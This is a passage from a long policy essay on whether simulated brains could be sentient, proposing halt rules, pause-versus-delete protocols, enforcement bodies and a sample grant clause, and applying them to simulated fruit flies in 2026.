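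This also limits what a laboratory can claim after a negative result. The review board in the earlier examples rejected any model with at least a 0.01% chance of being sentient. In the first example, a negative test reduces the chance of consciousness from 5% to 1.0%. Even if only one in ten conscious simulations were sentient, the chance of sentience would be about 0.1%, ten times the board's limit. A laboratory shouldn't be able to get a rejected project approved by running it and reporting that the marker was absent. The markers are more useful for monitoring projects the board has already approved.

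### Combining weak signs

With signs this weak, a rule that stops the work at the first one will raise too many false alarms, while a rule that waits for all of them may miss a conscious simulation. Suppose a laboratory watches for three signs, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 50%, and that their errors are independent. Stopping at the first sign would halt 87.5% of simulations that are not conscious, while waiting for all three would miss about 27% of those that are.

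| When the laboratory pauses | Conscious simulations caught | False alarms among unconscious ones |
|---|---|---|
| After any one sign | 99.9% | 87.5% |
| After at least two signs | 97.2% | 50% |
| Only after all three | 72.9% | 12.5% |

Pausing after two signs seems the best starting point. It causes no more false alarms than watching for a single sign, and it misses fewer than 3% of conscious simulations instead of 10%. If a pause causes little disruption because the laboratory can save the file and continue the next day, the board might prefer to pause after any one sign. But engineers who had to stop seven out of eight harmless runs would probably start to ignore the alarm.

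The errors won't be independent. An accurate copy of a waking brain might behave like an animal, have a high complexity index and contain a workspace simply because it is accurate. If simulations can't be conscious, all three signs would be false alarms with the same cause. Combining signs therefore protects mainly against ordinary mistakes, such as taking trained behaviour for pain or disorderly activity for wakefulness. It can't overcome the 10% ceiling in the example above.

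How many signs should be enough also depends on how worried the board was beforehand. A sign with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 50% is 1.8 times as likely in a conscious simulation as in an unconscious one, and when the starting chance is small, a positive result multiplies it by about 1.8. If a board member began at 0.008%, one sign would raise the estimate to about 0.014%, past the limit of 0.01%. A member who began at 0.001% would need four independent signs, since 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 is about 10.5. (This assumes that the signs are equally good evidence of sentience, which is generous to the complexity index, because it doesn't measure whether an experience feels good or bad.)

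A board could turn this into a halt rule with five parts:

- Before the first run, the board lists the signs, how the laboratory will measure each one and what result counts as positive.
- Signs that probably have the same cause count as one. Three different measures of complexity are one sign.
- Behaviour counts only if a version with scrambled connections doesn't show it after the same training.
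- If the simulation has no way of showing a sign, its absence isn't reassuring.
- The laboratory pauses after two signs, or after one if the board approved the project by a narrow margin.

These conditions would trigger a pause for investigation. Meeting them wouldn't establish that the simulation was conscious, and the board shouldn't require the laboratory to believe it was conscious before pausing.

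### Using tests of likeness

Linssen and Koene propose a large set of tests for a different purpose, to measure how closely an emulation resembles the brain it copies. Some compare how often neurons fire, how closely their firing is synchronised and how complex their response to a stimulus is. Others compare behaviour, using mazes, memory tests, puzzles and questions about personal memories. The aim is to match the original rather than to score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have difficulty reading.

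Linssen and Koene consider such tests necessary but not sufficient for judging an emulation's fidelity. Researchers haven't agreed on which tests to include or what results would be good enough. They also haven't agreed on which mental capacities give a being moral status, so Linssen and Koene don't claim that passing would entitle an emulation to the same treatment as the original.

The tests could help a board decide how much of what biologists know about the living animal applies to the simulation. Scientists have good evidence that mice feel pain. Little of that evidence would apply to a simulated mouse that resembled real mice in only one trained behaviour. If it also matched them in many tests it had not been trained on, a functionalist would have much less reason to treat the two differently. The board could require a pause when the simulation matched living mice on, say, eight out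 of ten tests that a scrambled version failed. The threshold would be arbitrary, but the laboratory would know it in advance.

The tests could also show when a low complexity index is falsely reassuring. Linssen and Koene point out that if a simulation's time steps are too large, its neurons may fire together when they shouldn't. The effect gradually disappears as the steps get smaller. Synchronized activity is easy to compress, so a model with this fault might have a low index and appear to be asleep. Before relying on a low index, a laboratory should halve the time step and measure the index again.

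A team building an emulation normally wants it to pass these tests, because passing means the work has succeeded. Under a halt rule, passing could stop the project, so the team might delay a test or choose ones it expected the model to fail. The board should therefore choose the tests and set their dates. If the laboratory skips a test it could have run, the board should count the model as having passed.

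## What happens at the limit and who could enforce it

A limit works only if people have decided in advance what a laboratory must do on reaching it, and if somebody can make the laboratory comply. A team whose simulated mouse has just shown two signs of consciousness will probably be excited as well as worried, and may still have supercomputer time booked, so that would be a bad time to start working out the rules.

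The laboratory has four possible responses. It can decline to start the run. It can pause the run and keep the saved state, a file that records the value of every variable at that moment. It can continue with safeguards, such as blocking the simulation's pain circuits. Or it can delete the simulation.

Declining to start is the only response that can't wrong a simulated subject, because no subject exists yet. It also gives up the most research, because it stops the work before anyone has seen any sign of consciousness. It is the natural response when a proposed model would go past the stopping stage. Once a simulation is running, the options are to pause it, continue it or delete it.

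### Pausing and deleting

A digital simulation can resume exactly where it stopped if the saved file includes every voltage, every synaptic strength and the position of the random-number generator. The neuron in the first section's example had reached −54.5 millivolts. Its next value is −54.025 millivolts whether the computer calculates it now or next year, so a conscious simulation could not notice the gap.

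Storage is also cheap. The simulated mouse cortex on Fugaku has 26 billion synapses, and storing the strength of each in four bytes would take 104 gigabytes. Even if the neurons' many compartments made the file ten times as large, it would fit on an ordinary hard drive, so lack of space is a poor reason to delete anything.

A mistaken pause, unlike a mistaken deletion, can also be corrected. Pausing a simulation that felt nothing sets the laboratory back a few weeks. If the simulation was suffering, the pause stops the suffering at once, and the board can still decide whether to restart, repair or delete it.

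Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death is bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly stops someone's experience and identity. He thinks emulations could have "partial deaths", in which an emulation is destroyed and restored from a backup, losing only its memories since the last save. But *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), which surveys people who work on preserving the dying for possible revival, notes that some supporters of emulation believe each branch immediately becomes a distinct person. On their view, ending any branch is a death.

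Suppose a laboratory copies a human emulation on Monday, runs the copy and pauses it on Wednesday. If it then deletes Wednesday's file and keeps Monday's, Sandberg would say that two days of memories were lost, while people who hold the branching view would say that a person died. The laboratory can avoid taking sides by saving the latest state of every copy. For 10,000 copies of the mouse cortex, this would need about a petabyte of storage at the lower estimate, which is a lot for a university department but not for a supercomputer centre.

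*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* objects to deleting a simulation because it opposes irreversibly destroying thoughts, perspectives or ideas in general, "except possibly by their owner". If the simulation is a person, then presumably it owns its thoughts, and the laboratory does not. The essay also suggests that whether a program can be read and copied may depend on the hardware, since some brain-like chips may hold their state in physical properties that nobody can read out exactly. Switching off such a chip would delete the simulation, so a board should ask to see a successful save and restart before it approves the first long run.

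Pausing a simulation indefinitely has much the same effect on the subject as deleting it. A thief or a careless colleague could also restart the stored file in the middle of whatever was hurting the subject. For a simulated animal that could only wake up in agony, deletion might be kinder, and laboratories already kill living animals whose suffering they can't relieve. Deletion is much harder to defend for a human emulation that hasn't asked to die. So the engineer on duty should be free to pause a simulation, but people outside the laboratory should decide whether to delete it.

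### When a late halt leaves no good option

A team that emulates a human brain might find, a week into the run, that the emulation is confused, frightened and unable to speak. Sandberg expects something like this because early brain scans may be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, which researchers have a duty to look after.

According to his 2014 paper, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, if it would be wrong to withdraw support from a living person in the same condition, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. Laboratories could then accumulate emulated "patients" who used a lot of computing power, contributed nothing to the research and had no realistic chance of a cure. It is also uncertain whether researchers could store such emulations while they tried to make a better version, according to Live Science.

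The team can keep the emulation running, which prolongs the distress, or pause it, which makes a person unconscious without their consent, perhaps for decades, in the hope that someone will learn how to repair them. Doctors do something similar when they put a badly injured patient into a coma, but they expect to wake the patient within weeks. Pausing still seems the lesser wrong. The team would not have faced this choice if a limit had stopped it before the first run.

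This argument for an early limit is much weaker for animals. Most people accept that researchers may kill a mouse painlessly, so a team that finds its simulated mouse in distress can stop the run without committing a second wrong, although stopping can't undo the distress.

### Sandberg's alternative to a ban

Sandberg would let the research continue but regulate how researchers treat the simulations. His 2014 paper starts from the assumption that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and that researchers should treat it accordingly. For virtual animals, he calls this the principle of analogy. He recommends it as a precaution, without claiming that emulated mice definitely feel pain, because he expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it.

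Under this principle, if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, suggests that an experiment too painful for a real animal may also be too painful for its emulation. He proposes giving virtual animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the model. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that he also wants scientists to ensure a high quality of life for their simulated subjects. They might have to improve a virtual environment that proved too boring and consider when euthanasia was appropriate.

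A virtual painkiller could be more precise than a real one. Morphine reaches the whole body and causes side effects. A modeller who knew which synapses carried pain signals could set their strength to zero, check that no signal got through and leave everything else unchanged.

For human emulations, Sandberg would assume consciousness and rights. They might need a right to run in real time so that they could talk to people outside the computer. He also recommends giving them strict privacy and legal protection, or else ownership of the hardware that runs them, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help protect them from illicit copying or editing. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press release about the paper, reports his conclusion that modellers themselves need to guard against software suffering.

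His best argument against a ban is that building the software may be the only way to learn whether it can suffer. He imagines asking a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain, and thinks the answer would be philosophically relevant. Like earlier proposals to experiment first, this would persuade functionalists more than supporters of integrated information theory.

As guidance for simulations that are already running, Sandberg's proposal is hard to fault. It falls short as a replacement for a limit.

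The principle needs an original to compare the simulation with. Blue Brain's simulated cortex was not a copy of any particular rat's, and a badly tuned draft may have seizures that no healthy mouse ever has. It is also unclear how closely a simulation must resemble the original. China's Digital Twin Brain has as many neurons as a person, but hardly anyone would treat it as one. Someone has to decide when a simulation is enough like an emulation for the principle to apply, which is as hard as choosing a stage at which to stop.

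Painkillers would defeat the purpose of research on pain. In other research, a modeller would have to know which circuits make an experience unpleasant to prevent suffering. Cutting off signals from the simulated body may not be enough, because people feel pain in limbs they have lost, and fear, breathlessness and hunger can be as bad as pain.

Treating a simulated mouse like a real mouse may also be a low standard. Jackson (2024), in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, reports that British scientists carried out 2,761,204 procedures on animals in 2022. About 1.5% of them, or 41,418, caused severe suffering. Animals are expensive to breed and house, which helps keep the numbers down. If a laboratory carried out one procedure on each of ten million simulated mice under the same rules, and the same share were severe, there would be about 150,000 severe procedures.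 Rules for simulated mice would therefore need to limit the number of copies and the hours they run, which animal law has had little reason to do.

### Who could stop a run

A limit can take effect before a run, during it or afterwards, and different people have power at each point.

| Enforcer | Source of power | When they can act | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | Grant money | Before a project and between its stages | Companies and self-funded researchers |
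| Ethics committees | Permission to begin | Before a project | Teams whose institutions don't review simulations |
| Supercomputer centres | Computing time | At any moment | Anyone whose model runs on a few processors |
| Journals | Publication | After the run | Companies, and anyone content to post results online |
| Data owners | Connectomes and recordings | When someone asks for the data | Anyone who has a copy or estimates the wiring |
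| Governments | Licences and penalties | At any stage, once a law exists | Laboratories in other countries |

Enforcement should probably start with funders. Public money paid for the Human Brain Project, and a funder can add a condition to a grant without waiting for Parliament. It can also release the money in stages, so a laboratory that ignores the limit loses the next payment.

Only someone with access to the machine can stop a run in progress. At a supercomputer centre, the operators can suspend a job within minutes, but they don't normally know what it simulates, so applicants would have to declare it. Centres also can't control models small enough to run elsewhere, such as a fly-sized network on a single graphics processor, because the processor's owner needs nobody's permission.

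Ethics committees already have suitable review practices, but most cover only research on human subjects, human tissue or living animals. A simulated mouse is none of these, so a proposal to run 10,000 simulated mice could go ahead without any committee seeing it.

Journals could require authors to show that an outside board had approved the simulation. But if editors refused to publish work that broke the limit, they might suppress the best evidence that a simulation had suffered. It would be better to publish the findings, state the breach clearly, and let the funder impose the penalty.

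Data owners can write conditions into the licence for a connectome, but they can't recall files that thousands of people have already downloaded. Owners have the most power over maps that don't exist yet, such as a complete mouse connectome.

### Simulated animals and the law

No animal-research law appears to cover simulated animals. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects living vertebrates other than humans, and living cephalopods such as octopuses. The European Union's 2010 directive on laboratory animals also applies only to live animals. A court would have to interpret "living" very broadly to include a simulation.

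US law is a poor model for extending animal protections to simulations. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, notes that the Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most. If Congress added "simulated animals" to the Act but kept these exclusions, the Act would not cover the mammal that researchers are most eager to simulate.

British law is a more useful model. The 1986 Act requires separate approval for the laboratory, the researcher and the project. Officials must check that the project replaces animals where possible, uses as few as it can and refines its methods to reduce suffering. They must also weigh the expected harm against the expected benefit. A board could apply nearly all of these requirements to a simulation.

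Animal research laws already cover the living animals whose brains supply the data. A British team that wants to record from a mouse, kill it and map its brain needs a licence for the procedures on the living animal. If Parliament allowed it, regulators could make that licence depend on how the team would use the map, but they would still have no control over simulations built from data already collected.

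### The British debate on brain organoids

Organoid research shows how an activity can fall into a gap between existing laws. Jackson finds that no regulator in Britain has decision-making authority over it. The Human Tissue Act 2004 protects people who donate tissue, but its definition of "relevant material" excludes cells that have divided in culture. Scientists usually grow brain organoids from banked cell lines, so they face fewer restrictions than they would with a sample taken straight from a patient.

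Parliament based the law on where material came from, before anyone needed to ask what it might become. As a result, living brain tissue gets less scrutiny than a biopsy, which Parliament presumably didn't intend. Simulations are even further outside the law because they contain no tissue.

Jackson would combine three bodies of law. Tissue law would supply donor protections, which matter for emulation too because a brain scan may reveal a great deal about a person. Embryo law would supply a time limit or developmental marker that reassures the public. Animal law would supply the duties to justify research and minimise suffering, perhaps with a few absolute rules, such as stopping at once on evidence of distress.

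Jackson and the philosopher Jonathan Birch disagree about who should oversee research on potentially sentient organoids. Birch has suggested the Animals in Science Committee, which already advises the British government on animal experiments. Its members could then see the trade-offs between the two kinds of research and recommend replacing animals with organoids where appropriate. Jackson sees merit in this but prefers a new specialist committee. Vets know how to recognise suffering in a mouse, but no profession knows how to recognise it in an organoid. The duty to replace sentient subjects could also become circular, with scientists replacing mice with organoids and then having to replace the organoids with mice.

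A board that oversaw simulations could face the same circularity. It can avoid this by comparing the expected suffering in animal research and simulations, as in the earlier example of 100 living mice and 100 simulated runs. This favours Birch's arrangement, because one committee would have both figures, though it would need to recruit some modellers. Jackson's proposed committee would at first only monitor developments and advise the health secretary, so it couldn't stop any research.

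### Asilomar and mirror-image bacteria

In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists met at Asilomar in California to discuss oversight of brain organoids. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA. The 2025 meeting's report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, argues for guidance more than binding rules.

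Participants thought that current organoids were unlikely to be sentient, though the largest have one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain. They did not think speculation justified prohibiting research. But they accepted that nobody could be confident that organoids would never develop morally important capacities, so they favoured continuous monitoring and a willingness to impose restrictions later. Patient advocates said they didn't want the research to slow down.

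Some participants proposed review triggers, meaning combinations of size, complexity and function that would make ethical review compulsory. The report leaves the thresholds to later academic work but recommends that practical guidelines should not normally wait for that work. For enforcement, several working groups suggested that journals could ask for proof of review, funders could make grants conditional on compliance, and professional societies could expect their members to comply, but nobody worked out the details.

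The most useful lesson brain simulation can take from organoid research may be the need for a central record. One group complained that without one, nobody knows how much organoid research is going on, and the same seems to be true of large brain simulations. A public register of each model's size, detail and number of copies would be cheap, and filling it in would not require a theory of consciousness.

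Participants at the Asilomar Conference also heard a warning based on the history of human genome editing. After 2015, several organisations produced overlapping advice on editing embryos, but few kept monitoring the field once attention moved to newer topics. International guidelines on stem cells have had only three substantial revisions in 18 years. A limit on brain simulation will need people whose continuing job is to monitor and update it.

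Biologists took a much firmer line on mirror life. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and every known organism uses the same forms. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then spread with few natural enemies. They argued that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should not support attempts. Some of the signatories had worked towards creating mirror-image cells.

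The call to halt work on mirror-image organisms shows that researchers will sometimes support a halt years before anyone can make the dangerous thing. The proposed limit covered only whole organisms, so chemists could still make mirror-image molecules for medicine. A limit on brain simulation could similarly allow work on the parts and restrict only certain ways of combining them.

However, the comparison with mirror bacteria makes restricting brain simulation look easier than it is. A mirror bacterium could kill the people deciding whether to allow it, so they have a selfish reason to hold back, while any harm from a simulated mouse would fall on the mouse. Chemists can also test whether a molecule is left-handed or right-handed, but there is no comparable test for sentience, so a board has to restrict features it can check and hope they indicate sentience.

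### Competing protectors

Chomanski is sceptical of giving enforcement to one central authority. He uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one party is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish that only the other can provide and is free to withhold. An emulation that depends on a single laboratory for electricity, memory and a tolerable environment fits this definition.

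A regulator could restrict what the laboratory does, but the emulation would also be at the regulator's mercy. Chomanski assumes that officials are much like scientists, mostly self-interested and often ill-informed. Companies could lobby them for licences. He cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and others that found no workable way to measure whether research ethics boards protect anyone. If such institutions struggle to protect children, he sees little reason to expect them to protect emulations any better.

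His solution is to let emulations choose who protects them. A human-like emulation that could earn money might pay a protection agency and switch to another if the service was poor. Or it might choose its citizenship, so that governments competed for its taxes. In either case, the agency or government would profit from treating it well, even if nobody cared about it.

This would help only after many other protections had succeeded. A laboratory that controls the hardware can refuse to transfer the file, and it could edit the emulation until it was satisfied with its current protector. An emulation that exists to undergo experiments would also have no time to earn a living.

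Chomanski accepts that competition of this kind won't work for simulated animals, which can't sign contracts. He suggests letting outsiders sue on the animals' behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits this would give people a financial interest in finding abuse, or even in abuse happening, and suggests that liability insurance might limit the problem.

Insurers could help enforce a limit. They would want to inspect a risky project before the first run and would charge less for a model with fewer copies. Lawsuits about suffering would fail, however, because no marker can prove that a simulation suffered. It would be easier to win a lawsuit over a broken agreement. If a laboratory agreed to run 20 copies but ran 2,000, an outsider could prove it from the computer's logs.

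Competition between regulators can also make things worse, because laboratories that could choose their own regulator would tend to choose the most lenient. The better version of Chomanski's idea is to let any of several independent bodies block a project. Suppose each of three bodies would miss 30% of the dangerous projects and wrongly block 10% of the harmless ones. If their errors were independent, together they would miss only 2.7% of the dangerous projects (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) but block 27.1% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Two bodies, such as a funder's board and a computing centre, may be a reasonable compromise.

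### Proportionate measures that run ahead

Birch thinks precautions should be proportionate to the risk. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he also argues that regulators of artificial sentience should consider where the technology could credibly go next, because a rule that suits only today's systems will be out of date when it takes effect. Arkhipov has already described simulating a whole mouse brain as the next step after the mouse cortex. On Birch's view, a board should be preparing rules for whole-brain simulations now.

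He judges whether a measure is proportionate by asking if it is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with how society handles comparable risks. He would put these questions to panels of ordinary citizens, because the answers depend on values as well as facts. A ban on all computational neuroscience would go further than necessary, while a voluntary pledge to treat simulations well might be inadequate. A ban on simulating mice would be hard to call consistent in a country that allows severe experiments on living ones.

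The philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki objects to precaution in organoid research on more basic grounds. Scientists could wrongly permit research on beings with high moral status, or wrongly forbid research on things without it. He thinks people who appeal to precaution need to argue that the first mistake is worse, but they assume it. Jackson replies that Żuradzki's objection applies mainly to bans. A milder precaution would try to minimise suffering without having to eliminate every chance of it, much as animal law already does.

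Żuradzki is right that the assumption needs an argument, and the answer may vary by case. Delaying an epilepsy treatment by five years could be worse than a one-in-a-million chance that a circuit of 3,000 neurons feels something. It is much less clear that delaying a human emulation would be worse than accidentally creating a damaged person.

### A sample clause

Metzinger's moratorium would need more detail before a funder could write it into a grant agreement. He gives an end date of 2050 but allows for an earlier or later one. The funder would have to decide when the ban starts, how long it lasts, which modelling work counts as knowingly risking consciousness, and what evidence would be enough to lift it.

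Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, support a narrower restraint. They consider four possible futures, depending on whether advanced AI is conscious and whether society believes it is, and judge the worst to be the one in which AI is conscious but society believes it isn't. They recommend avoiding research that aims to create conscious AI and working instead to reduce uncertainty about whether AI is conscious.

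A ban on intentionally creating conscious minds would hardly affect brain simulation, so the clause below refers mainly to what a model contains. It is a draft condition for a research grant and uses the five-member board described earlier. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. **Scope.** The laboratory will not run a model of an animal or human brain that represents more than 14,000 neurons and connects two or more regions neuron by neuron, unless the board has approved it. An agreed brain atlas settles what counts as a region. The rule applies whether the laboratory copied the wiring or estimated it. A unit that stands for several neurons counts as all of them, but a unit that stands for a whole region is exempt. Connecting two permitted models counts as building a new one.
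2. **Exclusions.** The board may not approve an emulation of a whole human brain, or any model, however small, whose builders intend it to be conscious.
3. **Approval.** Four of the five members must put the chance of sentience below 0.01%. The board also sets a maximum number of copies and simulated hours, including tuning runs.
4. **Replacing animals.** The board may approve a model above 0.01% if it demonstrably replaces experiments on living animals. The chance of sentience multiplied by the number of runs must be less than a tenth of the number of animals spared.
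5. **Start.** The clause applies from the day the grant begins. The laboratory pauses any existing run within 30 days and waits for the board's review.
6. **Halt.** If two of the agreed signs appear, or one where the board approved the model by a narrow margin, the engineer on duty pauses every copy and saves its latest state. The board meets within 14 days, and nobody restarts a copy before then.
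7. **Saved states.** The laboratory encrypts the files and logs every use. It deletes one only if four members agree in writing, after hearing from someone they have appointed to argue for the simulation's interests.
8. **Duration and repeal.** The clause lasts three years, after which the board votes to renew, change or end it. If the board doesn't vote, the clause continues for one more year and then lapses. The board may exempt a class of models earlier if new evidence persuades four members, including at least one functionalist, that the chance of sentience is below 0.01%.
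9. **Enforcement.** The laboratory enters every covered model in a public register. The funder keeps back a fifth of the grant until reviewers have inspected the code and logs. The computing centre receives a copy of the clause and suspends the job if the board asks it to.

The fourth condition allows a promising replacement for animal experiments but limits how many times the laboratory can run it. If a model with a 1% chance of sentience would spare 100 mice, the sum of that chance over all runs must stay below 10, so the laboratory can run the model fewer than 1,000 times.

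The extra year in the eighth condition is meant to prevent supporters of the ban from keeping it forever by refusing to vote, and opponents from ending it at the first deadline by staying away. Someone who gives more weight to precaution could reverse the default, so that the clause continues until the board repeals it.

The requirement to include a functionalist is deliberately one-sided. A board of people who think computers can't be conscious could exempt every model without examining any. A functionalist would have to find a reason in the model itself to exempt it.

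Someone looking for loopholes could still find them. A simulated infant like CyberChild would not be covered by the size limit, and its builders could avoid the ban on intentional creation by not admitting what they hoped to create. A large model of the brainstem alone would count as a single region, although Solms thinks feeling begins in the brainstem. A cautious funder could name the brainstem in the first condition.

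The larger gap is companies that spend their own money, because they sign no grant agreement. A computing provider or insurer might insist on similar terms, but a company with its own processors could do without either. To cover such companies, a government would have to make the clause a condition of a licence and penalise running a covered model without one.

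## Applying a limit to the simulated fruit flies of 2026

A condition in a research grant would not apply to a company like Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up. In early March 2026 its co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a video of a simulated fruit fly that walked through sand, cleaned dust off its antennae and then fed on slices of banana. On 8 March the chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). The company also said it wanted to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years.

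Six months later, Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published a complete wiring map of a male fly's nervous system, and within days hobbyists had connected simulations of it to video games. No agreed limit applied to these people, but their models are a good test of the sample clause and halt rule above.

### What Eon's fly contained

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

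1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as dust settling on the antennae, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model works out how that activity spreads.
3. The software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions to speed up, turn, groom or feed.
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

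Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) published the brain model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It has 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all with the same properties and connected as in the connectome. Software predicted from each neuron's appearance whether it excites or inhibits others. The team adjusted only one number by hand, the strength assigned to every synapse.

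The simulation leaves out much of a living fly. The model has no plasticity, so, as Andregg acknowledged, the fly can't form long-term memories. It also has no hormones, and nothing that would make a hungry fly respond differently from a full one. The neurons that move the legs are in the nerve cord, which isn't part of the female connectome Eon used. But some of the neurons that move the mouthparts are in the brain, and Eon used one of them, MN9, to control feeding. The simulation therefore follows the path from taste to feeding much further than the path from any sense to walking.

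### How the fly walked

According to Futurism, Wissner-Gross wrote that viewers were seeing "a copy of a biological brain" making a body move, rather than a learned policy that mimicked biology. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, disagreed in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), arguing that the walking and grooming were routines in the body model and that the connectome only switched them on.

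Eon's own technical account largely confirms the critics' view. The walking came from slightly modified controllers in NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated fly body, which had learned to imitate real flies. Two types of neuron in the brain model controlled steering and another controlled forward speed, but the brain model didn't control where each leg went. Eon compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

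Carboncopies is right in its main point, that a viewer can't tell from the walking whether the brain model is any good. A random signal might have produced a convincing walk too, and Brunton's team got one from a worm's connectome. Carboncopies slightly exaggerates in calling the routines "hard-coded", though, because the controllers learned them from data.

Eon also chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body, and used only a few of the more than 1,000 in a fly. The flickering visual neurons in the video had so little influence on the fly's behaviour that Eon calls them "decorative".

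### What the 91% measures

Andregg said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" but didn't explain the figure. It probably comes from the 2024 study, whose first author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions from the model, which had no body at the time, with experiments on living flies, and 91% agreed.

Most of those predictions came from one set of experiments. The team activated 106 neuron types in the model, one type at a time, to see whether MN9 would fire. They then used light to activate the same types in living flies and checked whether their mouthparts extended.

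| The model's prediction | Mouthparts extended | They didn't |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 will fire | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 won't fire | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This may be the source of the 95% that Futurism mentions and that Wright describes as how closely the virtual neurons' firing matches a real fly's. If so, Wright's description is a poor one, because the experiment checked only whether one movement occurred. Only 14 types produced the movement, so predicting "no" for every type would have been right 87% of the time. Without this set of experiments, the model's overall accuracy falls from 91% to 84%.

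That is still a good result for such a simple model, and the wiring evidently matters. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in all 100 runs with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 runs after they shuffled the strengths.

But the 91% mainly describes predictions about feeding and grooming circuits. It doesn't mean the simulated fly does 91% of what flies do, or that 91% of its brain activity is realistic. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, pointed out to The Verge that the simulated fly does not fly. In the model, every neuron is silent until someone stimulates it, and even the strongest sugar signal activates only 455 neurons, about 0.4% of the total.

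### What people said about its experience

Andregg wrote in his announcement that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but that Eon took seriously the possibility that it has experiences and was working to give it a rich environment. He went further in an interview for The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), saying that his group and its academic collaborators "think this fly is conscious in a limited sense" and that it can smell, see and taste.

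Responding to a smell is weak evidence of consciousness, since a smoke alarm also responds to smoke. The claim about seeing is weaker still, because the simulated fly's vision has so little effect on what it does. A better argument for Andregg's view is that if living flies have experiences, and those experiences depend on how signals flow through the brain's wiring, a model that copies the wiring might have some trace of them. Both assumptions are open to doubt, though neither is absurd.

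The philosopher Jonathan Birch told The Verge that nobody should ever say "uploaded animal", because emulating a brain leaves out the rest of the animal. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, thought that Eon had at best uploaded some of the fly's mind. The Carboncopies Foundation was mainly concerned with whether the model was an emulation. It wanted evidence that the neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing, and worried that exaggerated claims would damage the field's reputation.

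Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, says more bluntly in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), written after the hobby projects had spread, that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, or each neuron's electrical properties. He also found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate don't run a full loop from sensing to movement. These are strong reasons to deny that anyone has uploaded a fly. They also make consciousness less likely, but don't rule it out, because nobody knows how much of this detail consciousness requires.

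### The male connectome and the video games

The new map appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The map includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now trace signals from the brain to the neurons that move the legs.

By the following Monday, a simulated fly was playing the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. Its maker, the software engineer Alex Wormuth, turned each frame into signals for the fly's light-sensing neurons and turned the network's activity into movement and gunfire. He also tried to make the fly learn, according to PlayGround.ru's Russian report *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*. When the player's character takes damage, the software sends a pulse to two dopamine neurons as a punishment, which changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections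 in the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that stores memories. Wormuth says there is no proof yet that the fly learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed his tests of conditioning.

Other hobbyists connected the map to *Super Mario 64*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, and one gave the fly a fear response, according to Interia's Polish-language report *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty*. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a simulated fly that can parallel park and another that traded $100 of bitcoin. Arie Matsliah of Princeton told the Times that the projects fill gaps in the biology with things that aren't biological. He added that AI coding tools now let people build such a simulation with a few prompts.

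Wormuth doubts that his fly is conscious. The blogger Matt Webb doubts it too, but in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026) he admits to a "nagging feeling of wrongness". Webb doesn't want the experiments to stop, but he worries that people who treat a fly's connectome as a toy will find it easier to treat a cat's, or a baby's, the same way.

### Would a stopping stage have applied?

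The answer depends on which stage the regulator had chosen. The table applies some of the possible limits.

| Limit | Eon's fly | *Doom* fly | Planned mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 neurons, if flies might be sentient | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 7 million neurons, if only mammals might be | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Single regions only | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
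| No body | Forbidden | Forbidden if a game character counts | Forbidden if Eon adds one |
| No learning | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if Eon adds it |

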